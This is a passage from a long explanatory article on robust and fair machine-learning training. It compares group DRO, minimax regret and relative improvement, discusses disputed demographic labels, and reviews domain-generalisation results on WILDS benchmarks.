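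In Ghosal and Li's method, a photograph that is 60 per cent likely to show land counts as 0.6 of an example in one group and 0.4 in another. They estimate these probabilities by training a separate classifier on a few labelled examples. With 988 labelled photographs from CelebA, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4 per cent. Group DRO used labels for all 182,637 training and validation photographs and reached 88.7 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs. Somebody still has to choose the groups that the classifier learns to recognise.

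### When an algorithm finds the groups

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, go further and infer the training groups without group labels. Their method first trains a model briefly, assuming it will learn the shortcut first. It then scores each example by how much closer it lies, in the model's internal representation, to the average of its own class than to the average of the other class. Splitting the examples at the median score gives two groups of equal size, and further training penalises differences in loss between them. Finally, the method refits the last layer on validation data with human-supplied group labels and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

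ProME averaged 87.0 per cent worst-group accuracy across Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of online comments, compared with 83.9 per cent for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. In a sample of Waterbirds photographs, birds on the "wrong" background made up 68 per cent of the low-scoring half and 1 per cent of the other half, so the split found the examples that conflict with the shortcut.

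However, the inferred groups seem to contribute little to the final accuracy. On Waterbirds, four versions of the first stage differed by 12.2 points before the last layer was refitted and by only 1.25 points afterwards. Removing the penalty on differences between the inferred groups barely changed the final result. Most of the protection in this test appears to come from the labelled validation data, and so from groups that people had already named.

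A split into halves also cannot isolate a small group. At best it doubles the group's share, so the waterbirds on land, 1.2 per cent of the training data, would make up at most 2.3 per cent of their half. ProME's guarantee extends to a real group only if the group's data closely resemble one of the halves. Waterbirds on land differ from each half by at least 0.97 on a scale where 1 means no overlap, so almost nothing about them follows from the guarantee.

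Some methods use no group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues look for directions in a model's internal representation along which low-confidence examples vary most, and correct the model only along those directions. Without any group labels, their method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. It beat average-loss training by 6.1 points on intensive-care records, but by only 0.9 on records of heart patients. By contrast, when Alloula and colleagues ran Just Train Twice without using group labels to choose the final model, it beat average-loss training only on the digits.

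These methods are most likely to miss people whose errors form no pattern in the model's representation. Benchmarks would rarely reveal this, because they score the methods on groups that researchers have already identified. A group that nobody has measured can do badly under every method without affecting the results.

Algorithms may be more useful for suggesting causes for people to check. When Olesen and colleagues applied their clustering to another lung condition, they noticed heart-monitor cables in many of the images. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95 per cent of the images they checked from the worst cluster and 10 per cent of those from the best. Nobody had previously identified this shortcut. The approach depends on a person recognising what the images in a cluster have in common, which may be impossible if the model relies on something people cannot see.

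### Disputed categories

Correcting a group label assumes that a true label exists. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that race has no single true value. It is a social classification with several dimensions, including how people identify themselves and how others see them, and these can differ for the same person.

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, a reoffending dataset whose racial labels come from a sheriff's office in Florida. One of the journalists who made the data famous told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the office had assigned those labels. The dataset lists "Hispanic" as a race, whereas the US census classes it as an ethnicity. A sociologist studying imprisonment in Wisconsin found that one person's recorded race could change between records in the same jurisdiction. Worst-group accuracy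 on COMPAS therefore depends partly on the judgement of whoever recorded each person's race.

CelebA's gender labels record perceived gender, so the "blond men" in these experiments are people someone else labelled as men. These labels may be adequate for studying a shortcut based on appearance, but they are a poor basis for judging whether a system is fair to people of different gender identities.

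Benthall and Haynes argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) that systems using racial categories reinforce unequal classifications, while systems that ignore them can reproduce existing inequality. They propose replacing race with categories, found by an algorithm, that reflect patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues object that race still shapes how institutions treat people, so replacing the category leaves that problem unaddressed. They add that categories based on where people live may not suit courts or employers, and that people would interpret the new categories as race anyway.

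Distinguishing between training a system and judging it resolves part of this disagreement. Categories found by an algorithm can help in training if they track the cause of the errors. Skin tone, which some researchers have used instead of race to test face-analysis systems, may also help, because it directly affects the image. Neither can replace race in judging whether a system adds to racial inequality. An auditor needs the racial categories that matter in the setting and a record of who assigned them and how.

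## Should groups be compared by loss, regret or improvement?

Group DRO compares groups by raw loss, so a group that no model can predict well may receive all the weight in training. Regret and relative improvement avoid this by comparing each group's loss with the best a model could achieve for that group. But that best achievable loss depends partly on the data someone chose to collect, so both measures can make a neglected group look well served.

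### When a hard group takes all the weight

In the speech example, no model achieves a loss below 0.50 for callers on bad telephone lines. As long as every other group's loss stays below 0.50, group DRO optimizes only those callers' loss, even if it can barely be reduced. Słowik and Bottou point out that results for the other groups can then deteriorate until they are about as bad as those callers' results.

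Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, produced this failure on purpose. They trained a simple classifier on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, after flipping a fifth of the labels in one of the larger groups. The classifier could not fit the flipped labels, so that group always had the highest loss and group DRO trained only on it. They compared this with their own method, which trains on whichever group's examples do most to lower the average loss across groups. On test data with correct labels, the worst group's loss was 0.35 with group DRO and 0.25 with their method, even though group DRO is meant to reduce that loss.

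Missing information has a similar effect. Konti and colleagues consider two groups of patients from the same population, where doctors gave one group all the tests the other had, plus others. They prove that if the model can ignore the extra results, the lowest achievable loss is never higher for the group with more tests. The other group may then have the highest loss because their doctors ordered fewer tests, even if the model makes the best possible use of the results it has.

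A designer can limit any one group's influence on training by minimising the average loss of the k worst-off groups, as *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) proposes. This caps each group's weight at 1/k, whatever the reason for its high loss, whereas comparing groups by regret or improvement instead of loss addresses the reason itself.

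### Minimising the largest regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, replace each group's loss with its regret. If L_g(θ) is the loss of model θ on group g and L_g* is that group's lowest achievable loss, the objective is

minimise over θ: max over g of [L_g(θ) − L_g*]

Comparing groups by regret or improvement instead of loss matters when an adversary picks the group. It makes no difference under average-loss training, because subtracting a constant from each group's loss lowers every model's average by the same amount.

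Their main example has two distributions. One always produces 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1. The designer must choose a single guess for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared distance between the guess and the number produced. A guess of 0.3 is off by 0.2 on the fixed number, for a loss of 0.04. On the coin it is off by 0.3 half the time and by 0.7 the other half, for an average loss of 0.29.

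| Guess | Loss on fixed number | Loss on coin | Worst loss | Regret on fixed number | Regret on coin | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6 and minimax regret selects 0.3. Compared with 0.3, selecting 0.6 lowers the loss on the coin by 0.03 and raises the loss on the fixed number by 0.21. The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better guess for the pair.

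The difference is starker if the designer may guess any number. The loss on the coin is 0.25 plus the squared distance between the guess and 0.5. The 0.25 comes from the coin's randomness, so no guess can remove it. DRO returns 0.5, the coin's mean, and would do so for any fixed number between 0 and 1. Minimax regret returns 0.3, halfway between the two means.

Regret also has a statistical advantage, because it varies less from sample to sample than raw loss. Agarwal and Zhang prove that with squared loss and a convex class of models, the largest regret can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, if some model has almost no regret on any group. Under the same conditions on the loss and the models, they show that the gap between DRO's worst-case loss and its optimum may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n. At these rates, a hundred times as much data would reduce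 the largest regret a hundredfold but DRO's gap only tenfold.

They also give an example in which comparing groups by regret leads to the worse choice. In their version one loss is slightly above 0.5, and the table uses 0.51 for it.

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| L | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| M | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

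Minimax regret selects L and DRO selects M. Moving from L to M raises group 1's loss by only 0.01 and lowers group 2's by 0.50, so choosing L over M is hard to justify.

Model K causes this problem. It is perfect for group 1 and useless for group 2, so nobody would deploy it, but it sets group 1's lowest loss at zero and so gives both L and M high regret for that group. Without K, group 1's lowest loss would be 0.50, the worst regrets of L and M would be 0.50 and 0.01, and minimax regret would select M. A model that nobody would deploy can therefore change the choice between two others. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this could happen in practice when the best model for a group has overfitted to it.

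### How large a gap is acceptable?

Raw loss and regret are two settings of a more general objective. Słowik and Bottou subtract a constant r_k, which they call a calibration constant, from the loss C_k of each group:

minimise over θ: max over k of [C_k(θ) − r_k]

The objective is group DRO if all the constants are equal, and minimax regret if each constant is the group's lowest achievable loss. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment also has this form, with constants that depend on the number of examples in each group.

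Słowik and Bottou prove that every robust model implies a set of group weights, and their Theorem 3 is the converse. Whatever the weights, a local minimum θ* of the weighted average is also a local minimum of the calibrated objective with r_k = C_k(θ*).

With these constants, every group's calibrated loss is zero at θ*. If θ* were not a local minimum of the calibrated objective, the largest calibrated loss would be below zero for some nearby model. Every group's loss would then be lower than at θ*, and so would the weighted average. That contradicts the assumption that θ* minimises the average locally.

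Average-loss training therefore corresponds to a set of constants. In the speech example it yields Model 1, with losses of 0.10 for accent A and 0.60 for accent B. Using these losses as the constants gives Model 1 a worst calibrated loss of 0 and Model 2 one of 0.10, so Model 1 ranks first. It does so whenever B's constant exceeds A's by more than 0.40. A designer who picks Model 1 is acting as if B speakers could fairly have over 40 more errors per 100 words than A speakers.

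The theorem also means that "we used DRO" gives the people a model serves little assurance. Any compromise between groups that average-loss training can reach on some mixture also solves some calibrated DRO problem, so an outsider needs to know which constants were used.

Słowik and Bottou argue that people can discuss constants more easily than weights, because constants have natural reference points. They recommend using the lowest loss reachable for each group alone. A designer would find the best model for each group separately and ask whether those losses are acceptable. If a group's loss is too high, robust training cannot help, since no shared model can do better for that group than its own best model. The designer should then find out why the group is hard to predict. If the losses are all acceptable, the designer can use DRO with these constants to look for one model that does nearly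 as well for each group as that group's best model.

The lowest loss is hard to find for a small group. Słowik and Bottou suggest adding other groups' data at a reduced weight, tuned to give that group the best results. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, estimate the lowest losses with a separate optimisation. Errors in these estimates bias the main training steps, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the bias stays under control.

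Konti and colleagues estimate the loss to subtract for each group by choosing and training a model on part of the group's data and measuring its loss on the rest. They then lower the estimate, because one that is too high would hide some of the group's regret and leave it with too little weight. The margin is wider for small groups. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, it cut the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, which increased the hospital's apparent room for improvement by 0.21. Because only 0.027 was subtracted, the hospital was again compared on something close to its raw loss.

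Their results on medical data are mixed. They first compared their method with several others on heart-disease records from four hospitals, altered so that no two hospitals recorded the same features. Their method had a worst-group regret of 0.219, higher than the others' 0.178 to 0.201, and they say unreliable estimates for small hospitals are a likely cause. On health-survey data arranged to make the groups' lowest losses differ more, their method had a worst-group regret of 0.278, lower than the others' 0.299 to 0.373. With the survey's original groups, whose lowest losses were similar, group DRO on the features that all groups shared had a worst-group loss of 0.523, lower than their method's 0.548.

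The methods differ in more than the scale, so these comparisons are only suggestive. Konti and colleagues also tested each component separately and concluded that regret helps when the groups' lowest losses differ and a designer can estimate them reliably. Reliable estimates are hardest to get for the groups with the fewest records.

### Fairness as bargaining

Minimax regret counts a shortfall of 0.05 as equally serious for a group that could gain 0.50 from a good model and for one that could gain only 0.05. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose comparing shares of the achievable gain instead. Let L_g(θ₀) be group g's loss under a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone. Then

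relative improvement of g = [L_g(θ₀) − L_g(θ)] / [L_g(θ₀) − L_g*]

Relative improvement is 100 per cent if the shared model is as good for the group as the best model for that group alone, zero if it is only as good as the baseline, and negative if it is worse than the baseline. The designer picks the model with the highest minimum relative improvement across groups.

Han and colleagues use bargaining theory from economics to interpret the choice of a shared model as a negotiation. Each group is a player who wants a low loss. If the players fail to agree, everyone gets the baseline. Each player's ideal outcome is the best model for that group alone. Four ways of comparing groups match four known solutions from bargaining theory.

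| The designer optimises | Bargaining solution | Same choice after adding a constant to one group's losses? | Same choice after multiplying one group's losses? | No group worse off than under the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss (group DRO) | Rawlsian | No | No | No |
| Smallest gain over the baseline | Egalitarian | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worst regret | Equal loss | Yes | No | No |
| Lowest relative improvement | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes |

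Adding a constant to all of one group's losses can change DRO's choice. In the coin example, if the coin's losses were all 0.25 lower, DRO would choose 0.3 instead of 0.6. The constant cancels out of the other three measures because each uses differences between a group's own losses.

The last column assumes that the designer could choose the baseline model. Choosing it would give every group a relative improvement of zero, so the model with the largest minimum improvement cannot leave any group below zero. The same argument applies to maximizing the smallest gain, but not to minimizing the worst regret, because the baseline may have a large worst regret.

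Economists characterise bargaining solutions by axioms, and Han and colleagues use these to separate the criteria further. All of them treat groups symmetrically, which means that a group of 100 people bargains on equal terms with a group of 10,000. With two groups, relative improvement is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Pareto optimality:** no available model is better for one group and at least as good for the other.
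- **Symmetry:** swapping the groups' names swaps their outcomes and changes nothing else.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying a group's losses by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not affect the choice.
- **Individual monotonicity:** if more models become available, but the baseline and the other group's lowest loss stay the same, a group does not end up worse off.

Choosing a model by worst loss, smallest gain or worst regret guarantees only a weaker form of Pareto optimality, in which no other model is better for every group. This drawback is modest because Han and colleagues show that the two forms coincide when the loss is strictly convex, and a designer can also break ties by helping the second-worst-off group. With more than two groups, no rule meets all four conditions, and relative improvement needs such a tie-break and a modified form of monotonicity.

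Unlike relative improvement, the smallest-gain rule guarantees that adding models to the available set leaves no group worse off, as long as the baseline stays the same. Han and colleagues therefore present the axioms as a guide to choosing a criterion and do not claim that their own criterion is always best.

Scale invariance is the most important of these properties and also the most debatable. It is attractive when groups' losses are in units that nobody can compare. But if a missed diagnosis harms one group of patients ten times as much as another, a designer may want to multiply that group's losses by ten. Under relative improvement, this doesn't change the choice, because the factor of ten cancels. A designer who can compare harms across groups therefore has a reason to prefer a measure that reflects the size of those harms.

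### Who gains in North Dakota and Hawaii?

Han and colleagues compared the criteria on the 2018 American Community Survey, predicting the logarithm of full-time workers' income. One test used age as the only input and compared white and non-white workers in North Dakota. The achievable gain over a constant prediction was about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. The table shows what percentage of its achievable gain each group received.

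| Criterion | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | −74% | 82% |
| Relative improvement | 57% | 57% |

If the white workers' achievable gain is one unit, the non-white workers' is ten. Minimax regret leaves the white workers 1.74 units above their lowest loss and the non-white workers 1.8 units above theirs, so their regrets are almost equal. The white workers' 1.74 units is more than their whole achievable gain, so the model predicts their incomes less accurately than a constant would.

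Han and colleagues regard this as a failure of regret. The negative figure is a strong reason against the model, since white workers would be better off without it. But switching to relative improvement lowers white workers' error by about 1.3 units and raises non-white workers' error by 2.5. If a unit of error matters equally to both groups, non-white workers lose more than white workers gain. The equal percentages do not show whether that is fair.

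The direction reverses in Hawaii, where age predicted incomes much better for white workers than for non-white workers, and white workers' achievable gain was 3.48 times as large. Minimax regret gave white workers 78 per cent of their achievable gain and non-white workers 24 per cent. So neither scale consistently favours a racial minority. Under minimax regret, whichever group has more to gain from the available inputs gets a larger share of its achievable gain.

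The two groups often differed in achievable gain. Across 400 combinations of state, grouping and input, the ratio between their gains ranged from 0.04 to 3.48. It was between 0.8 and 1.25 in 27 per cent of cases, and one group's gain was more than double the other's in 26 per cent. These models each had a single input. With four inputs, the ratio for race fell from 3.48 to 1.71 in Hawaii and rose from 0.10 to 0.32 in North Dakota, where the gains were still far from equal. Better data can therefore make the choice of scale matter less.

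### Improvement on what?

A designer who uses relative improvement also has to choose a baseline, and that choice can change the result. This happens in the example of the fixed number and the coin when the designer can guess any number. With a baseline guess of 0, the best guess by relative improvement is about 0.17, which gives both distributions 56 per cent of their achievable gain. With a baseline of 1, it is about 0.36, which gives both 92 per cent. With a baseline of 0.3, it is the baseline itself, because every other guess is worse than 0.3 for at least one of them.

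Han and colleagues recommend an easily interpreted baseline that does not use the inputs, such as the overall average or the most common class. They warn against using an average-loss model or any other model that already includes a compromise between groups, because the achievable gain would partly reflect that compromise. They allow an existing system in some cases, if it uses fewer inputs and has a clear meaning as a starting point. In their view, changing the baseline defines a different bargaining problem, so testing cannot show that one baseline is correct.

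If the baseline is an existing system, users can see whether they gain or lose from a change. But suppose the speech company already uses Model 1 and the only alternative is Model 2. Accent A would have nothing to gain, so the formula would divide by zero. A rule that no group may do worse than the baseline would reject Model 2 because it doubles A's loss, even though it halves B's. Such a rule protects people whom the current system already serves well, whether or not they got that advantage fairly.

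A very weak baseline has the opposite problem. A recogniser that transcribes nothing has a loss of 1.00, so promising to do no worse than that protects nobody. Choosing a baseline therefore involves judging what performance each group is entitled to keep.

### Who pays for bad data?

Suppose callers on bad telephone lines are hard to understand because the company bought cheap equipment for their region. The lowest achievable loss is 0.10 on clear lines and 0.50 on bad ones. The baseline is an old recogniser with losses of 0.50 and 0.70. The company can choose between three new models.

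| | Loss, clear lines | Loss, bad lines | Worst loss | Worst regret | Lowest relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.56 | **0.08** | 70% |
| Model 4 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.10 | **75%** |
| Model 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.30 | 25% |

If the company compares groups by raw loss, it picks Model 5. Compared with Model 4, Model 5 makes 3 fewer errors per 100 words for callers on bad lines and 20 more for callers on clear lines. This helps the callers harmed by the cheap equipment only a little, and it greatly harms callers who had no part in the decision to buy it.

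If the company compares groups by regret, it picks Model 3. Callers on clear lines then have the larger regret, 0.08 against 0.06, so they count as the worse served, even though the model gets 18 per cent of their words wrong and 56 per cent of the words of callers on bad lines. This comparison leaves out errors caused by the equipment. If better equipment would allow a loss of 0.15 on the bad lines, those callers' regret under Model 3, measured against that loss, would be 0.41. A company can therefore reduce a group's measured regret by collecting worse data about it.

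Relative improvement selects Model 4, which is slightly better for the callers on bad lines. Their poor equipment limits their achievable gain to 0.20, half that of the other callers, so each error takes away twice as large a share of it. But Model 4 still scores 85 per cent of the possible improvement for these callers, even though they lose more than half their words. Relative improvement also becomes unreliable as data get worse. The error in Han and colleagues' statistical guarantee is inversely proportional to the smallest achievable gain of any group, so a group with almost nothing to gain can make the whole comparison untrustworthy.

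Whether it is fair to subtract a group's lowest achievable loss depends on why that loss is high. Regret is the same in the three cases below, though they differ morally.

| Cause of a high lowest loss | Do people suffer the errors? | Could someone reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the records | Not when the model is right and the record wrong | Yes, by correcting the records |
| Poor or missing inputs | Yes | Yes, by measuring better or measuring more |
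| Real chance in the outcome | Yes | Not with present knowledge |

When Piratla and colleagues flipped labels, a correct prediction could count as an error even though nobody received a wrong answer. Subtracting such errors is clearly right. Subtracting is also reasonable when the outcome is truly random, as in the coin example, because nobody could have done better. But when the inputs are poor, people do receive wrong answers that somebody could have prevented.

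Researchers often call all three causes "noise" or "irreducible error". *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) divides the gap in error between two groups into parts due to noise, to a model that is too simple, and to variation between training samples. It shows that if the noise differs, giving the groups equal expected error requires either more information or additional error of the other two kinds. Accepting the additional error would usually mean serving the better-off group worse. But the paper notes that measuring more variables may reduce the noise, so the error is irreducible only for someone limited to the variables already recorded.

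Wang, Gao and He (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, similarly separate discrimination inherent in the data distribution from discrimination due to choices made in developing the model. They find that existing methods effectively remove discrimination due to model development on standard tabular data, but could deal much better with inherent discrimination when values are missing. Missing values often result from someone's decision about what to record, so people may still be responsible for discrimination classed as inherent.

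A designer usually cannot tell from the loss what caused it. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that noise is defined relative to the best possible classifier, which is rarely available, so researchers often cannot estimate noise directly. An outcome that looks random may depend on something nobody measured. Anyone who wants to subtract the error should therefore have to investigate how the data were collected.

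Regret or relative improvement is usually the better scale for training when groups differ in difficulty, because raw loss can direct effort to errors that no available model can fix. Raw loss is better for judging whether the service is good enough, once the records are correct, because it measures the errors people experience. The speech company could train with regret and still report that callers on bad lines lose more than half their words. That would give it a reason to replace the equipment and to offer those callers a human operator until it does.

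## Who is left out when the set is built from places and data sources?

Measuring a group's raw loss, regret or relative improvement requires data from that group. None of these can be measured for a hospital that has never shared a record, yet a company may still sell that hospital a model trained on other hospitals' records. A domain is a source of data, such as a hospital, a region or a camera, whose distribution differs from that of other sources. Training a model on some domains and using it on others is called domain generalisation.

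Group DRO offers little protection to places that supplied no data, and in benchmark tests it has rarely helped with new places. Places with little data can also be left out, because researchers often drop them from the score as too small to measure.

### What a mixture cannot contain

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) assembles ten datasets for testing models on shifts that occur in practice. It models the training and test data as mixtures Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution of domain d and q_d is its share. In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in the training data and only the shares change. In domain generalisation, the test domains do not appear in the training data. Group DRO's adversary can raise a domain's share from 1 to 100 per cent, but it cannot give weight to a domain with no training examples.

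One of the ten tasks is to estimate household wealth in African countries from satellite images. Researchers have used metal roofs as a sign of wealth in Kenya and Uganda, but Koh and colleagues warn that in other countries they may be a sign of poverty. Suppose 70 per cent of metal-roofed households are wealthy in one training country and 90 per cent in another. In any mixture of the two, the figure lies between 70 and 90 per cent, so group DRO never tests the model against a country where it is 30 per cent.

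A new domain that is close to some mixture of the training domains still gets a partial guarantee. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a share δ of the probability must be moved to turn the nearest mixture into the new domain. The expected loss in the new domain is then at most δ plus the highest expected loss in any training domain. If the worst training hospital has an expected loss of 0.10, the limit is 0.15 when δ is 0.05 and 0.70 when δ is 0.60. Calculating δ requires data from the new hospital.

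The places without data are also not a random sample. According to Koh and colleagues, most African countries go at least four years between national surveys of wealth or consumption, and seven had never held one or had gone more than a decade without one. Estimates from satellite images would be most useful in these countries, but are hardest to check there.

### Stable features and extrapolation

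One alternative is to look for features whose link with the label is the same in every training domain, in the hope that it also holds elsewhere. For example, hospitals stain tissue samples differently, so a tumour detector that ignores stain colour may work better in a new hospital. The CORAL method penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the model's internal features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best classifier differs between domains.

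Making a rule stable can make it less accurate. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, point out that a diagnostic system with 60 per cent accuracy in every population is stable but may be of no practical use. A stable rule may also not exist, as in the example of the roofs.

Other methods extrapolate from the differences between training domains. Risk extrapolation, developed by David Krueger and colleagues, lets the adversary give some domains negative weights, as long as the weights sum to one. If metal roofs are equally common in the two training countries, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 produce a population in which 60 per cent of metal-roofed households are wealthy. Lowering that share to 30 per cent takes weights of 3 and −2. The designer has to decide how far to extrapolate, and no choice of weights prepares the model for a roofing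 material that neither country uses.

Anchor regression also prepares a model for larger versions of the shifts seen in training. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases. The method improved predictions for new hospitals, especially those least like the training hospitals. This suggests that the differences between known hospitals contain useful information about unknown ones.

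*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that minimising the worst loss over unseen domains is impossible without restrictions on how domains may differ. Tsibulsky and colleagues prove a related result for simple linear classifiers with two or more input features: if domains can differ in any way, good performance on any number of training domains cannot in general guarantee good performance on new ones.

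They also prove a positive result under the strong assumption that the inputs for each label follow a bell-shaped distribution that differs between domains only in position and scale. The number of training domains needed then grows with 1/ε², where ε is the share of new domains in which the model may miss its target. Reducing ε from 10 to 5 per cent takes about four times as many hospitals, and extra records from the same hospitals are no substitute.

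Even this guarantee requires the training hospitals to be a random sample of all hospitals, but those that share records may be larger or better equipped than the rest. Wang, Bai and Yang (2026) argue in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* that existing theory largely fails to explain why generalising across domains is difficult.

### What the first WILDS tests found

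Koh and colleagues compared average-loss training with group DRO, CORAL and IRM. The table gives four of their results, in per cent.

| Task | What is new in the test data | Score | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | No new groups | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Tumours in tissue samples | Hospital | Average accuracy | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
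| Land use in satellite images | Years | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 30.8 |

(F1 combines the share of a species' photographs that the model finds with the share of its labels for that species that are right. Macro F1 is the plain average over species.)

Group DRO clearly helped on only one of the ten datasets, CivilComments, which was also the only one without new domains. Its groups are comments that mention particular identities, such as Muslim or female, and all of these groups appear in the training data.

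Models trained on average loss were least accurate on the satellite images from Africa, at 32.3 per cent, compared with between 55.4 and 59.1 per cent for Asia, Europe, the Americas and Oceania. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also reports that Africa was generally the worst region in its experiments.

A shortage of training images can't fully explain why the model failed on African images from 2016 onwards. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, count 1,582 African images and 1,641 from Oceania among the 76,863 used for training, yet accuracy was highest in Oceania. The model was also right on 69.1 per cent of other African images from before 2013, the period the training images come from.

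Koh and colleagues suggest that African infrastructure may have changed more over the period and may look less like that of regions with plenty of data. The mix of land uses also differs, with far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes. When they replaced half of the training images with ones from 2013 to 2018, worst-region accuracy rose to 48.6 per cent. None of the robust methods beat average-loss training on this measure, so newer images helped far more than changing the objective.

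The group DRO result is weak evidence about whether the method protects regions, because the groups in this experiment were years. The adversary could put more weight on 2004 or 2011, but not on Africa, and it couldn't create images from 2016.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, allow the best prediction rule to differ from place to place. Their method, LADDER, represents each image in two parts, one for its content and one for its style, such as lighting or background. It then works as follows:

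1. Train a separate classifier on the content of each training domain's images.
2. Collect unlabelled images from the new domain and measure how far their styles are from those of each training domain.
3. Select the nearest few training domains and give the closer ones more weight.
4. Average the scores of their classifiers using these weights.

On the satellite images, where the training domains were again years, LADDER raised overall accuracy from 46.7 to 50.2 per cent. Worst-region accuracy rose from 30.7 to 31.5 per cent, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Weighting every year's classifier equally gave an overall accuracy within about half a point of LADDER's, so most of the gain did not come from matching styles.

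Matching mattered much more for camera traps. LADDER was 61.7 per cent accurate on photographs from new cameras, compared with 42.3 per cent for average-loss training. When Jiang and colleagues matched all the new cameras as a single domain, accuracy was only 41.2 per cent. The gain therefore depended on identifying which photographs came from the same camera.

This makes it easier to include a new place, because no one has to be paid to label its images. But LADDER still averages classifiers from known places, and its error bound grows with the distance from the new place to the nearest known one. Jiang and colleagues leave extrapolation beyond such averages to future work.

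Crasto and Rolf ran the test missing from the first WILDS results, with continents as the groups. Group DRO raised worst-region accuracy from 47.6 to 50.0 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 67.1 to 65.0. The gain is uncertain because each figure is an average of only three runs. Their best method reached 55.8 per cent in the worst region and 66.6 on average. It gives each continent its own output layer and weights the layers using the image's coordinates, so the prediction for a place can combine layers from several continents.

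Coordinates also helped in countries with no training data. In the wealth task, the score is the lower of two correlations between predicted and actual wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. It was 0.45 with average-loss training, 0.41 with group DRO on urban and rural groups, and 0.57 with the best method that used coordinates.

The choice of network may matter more than these methods. In Crasto and Rolf's experiments, average-loss training alone reached 47.6 per cent accuracy in the worst region, 15 points higher than in the original WILDS tests by Koh and colleagues. Crasto and Rolf started from CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and captions, while the original tests used a smaller network. Other details also differed, so the 15 points are only a rough estimate of the network's effect.

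Londschien and colleagues found that a hospital with very few records of its own should use a model trained on other hospitals' data unchanged. A hospital with more records should refit that model, and one with enough records gains nothing from the external data. Hospitals with few records therefore depend most on what other hospitals chose to record.

### Which places count in the score?

Koh and colleagues chose a different score for each task. For satellite images, they used performance in the worst region, because a model should not do well only where data are plentiful. For wheat detection, they averaged performance across photography sessions so that sessions with many images would not dominate. For product reviews, they used the accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile to test whether models performed consistently across users. For the camera-trap task, they used macro F1 because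 rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor.

The same improvement can raise one score more than another. The table shows how a gain of five percentage points in one region would change three possible scores, based on Crasto and Rolf's counts of the satellite test images.

| Region that gains 5 points | Test images | Overall accuracy | Average over regions | Worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
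| Africa | 2,593 | +0.59 | +1.00 | +5.00 |
| Americas | 8,024 | +1.81 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Oceania | 666 | +0.15 | +1.00 | 0 |

A team would do best to work on the Americas if it were judged on overall accuracy, but only on Africa if it were judged on the worst region. In the average over regions, one image from Oceania has as much weight as 12 from the Americas. Overall accuracy does not weight people equally either, because it gives every image the same weight, and Asia has more than half of the world's population but only 22 per cent of the test images.

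Scoring a model by its accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile also leaves people out, because accuracy for everyone below that point could fall to zero without changing the score. Tsibulsky and colleagues instead minimise the share of domains that miss a set standard. If the standard is 90 per cent, a hospital at 89 per cent counts the same as one at 20 per cent, so a designer with limited resources would do best on this measure by helping the hospitals closest to passing.

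The score affects which model people use as well as how they describe it. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) finds that tuning separately for each score is crucial on both the camera-trap and the satellite data. Scores can also rank methods differently. On the camera-trap data, LADDER had the highest accuracy, but ARM-CML had a higher macro F1, at 14.7 per cent against LADDER's 11.6. An ecologist who wants to track rare species might therefore prefer ARM-CML, even though it labels fewer photographs correctly.

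### Small places removed as noise

The satellite data have a sixth region, called "Other", with 42 training images and four test images. Jiang and colleagues exclude it from worst-region accuracy because the standard WILDS evaluation does. Excluding it makes statistical sense because, with four test images, a single error changes accuracy by 25 points, and a model that is right half the time would get all four wrong one time in 16.

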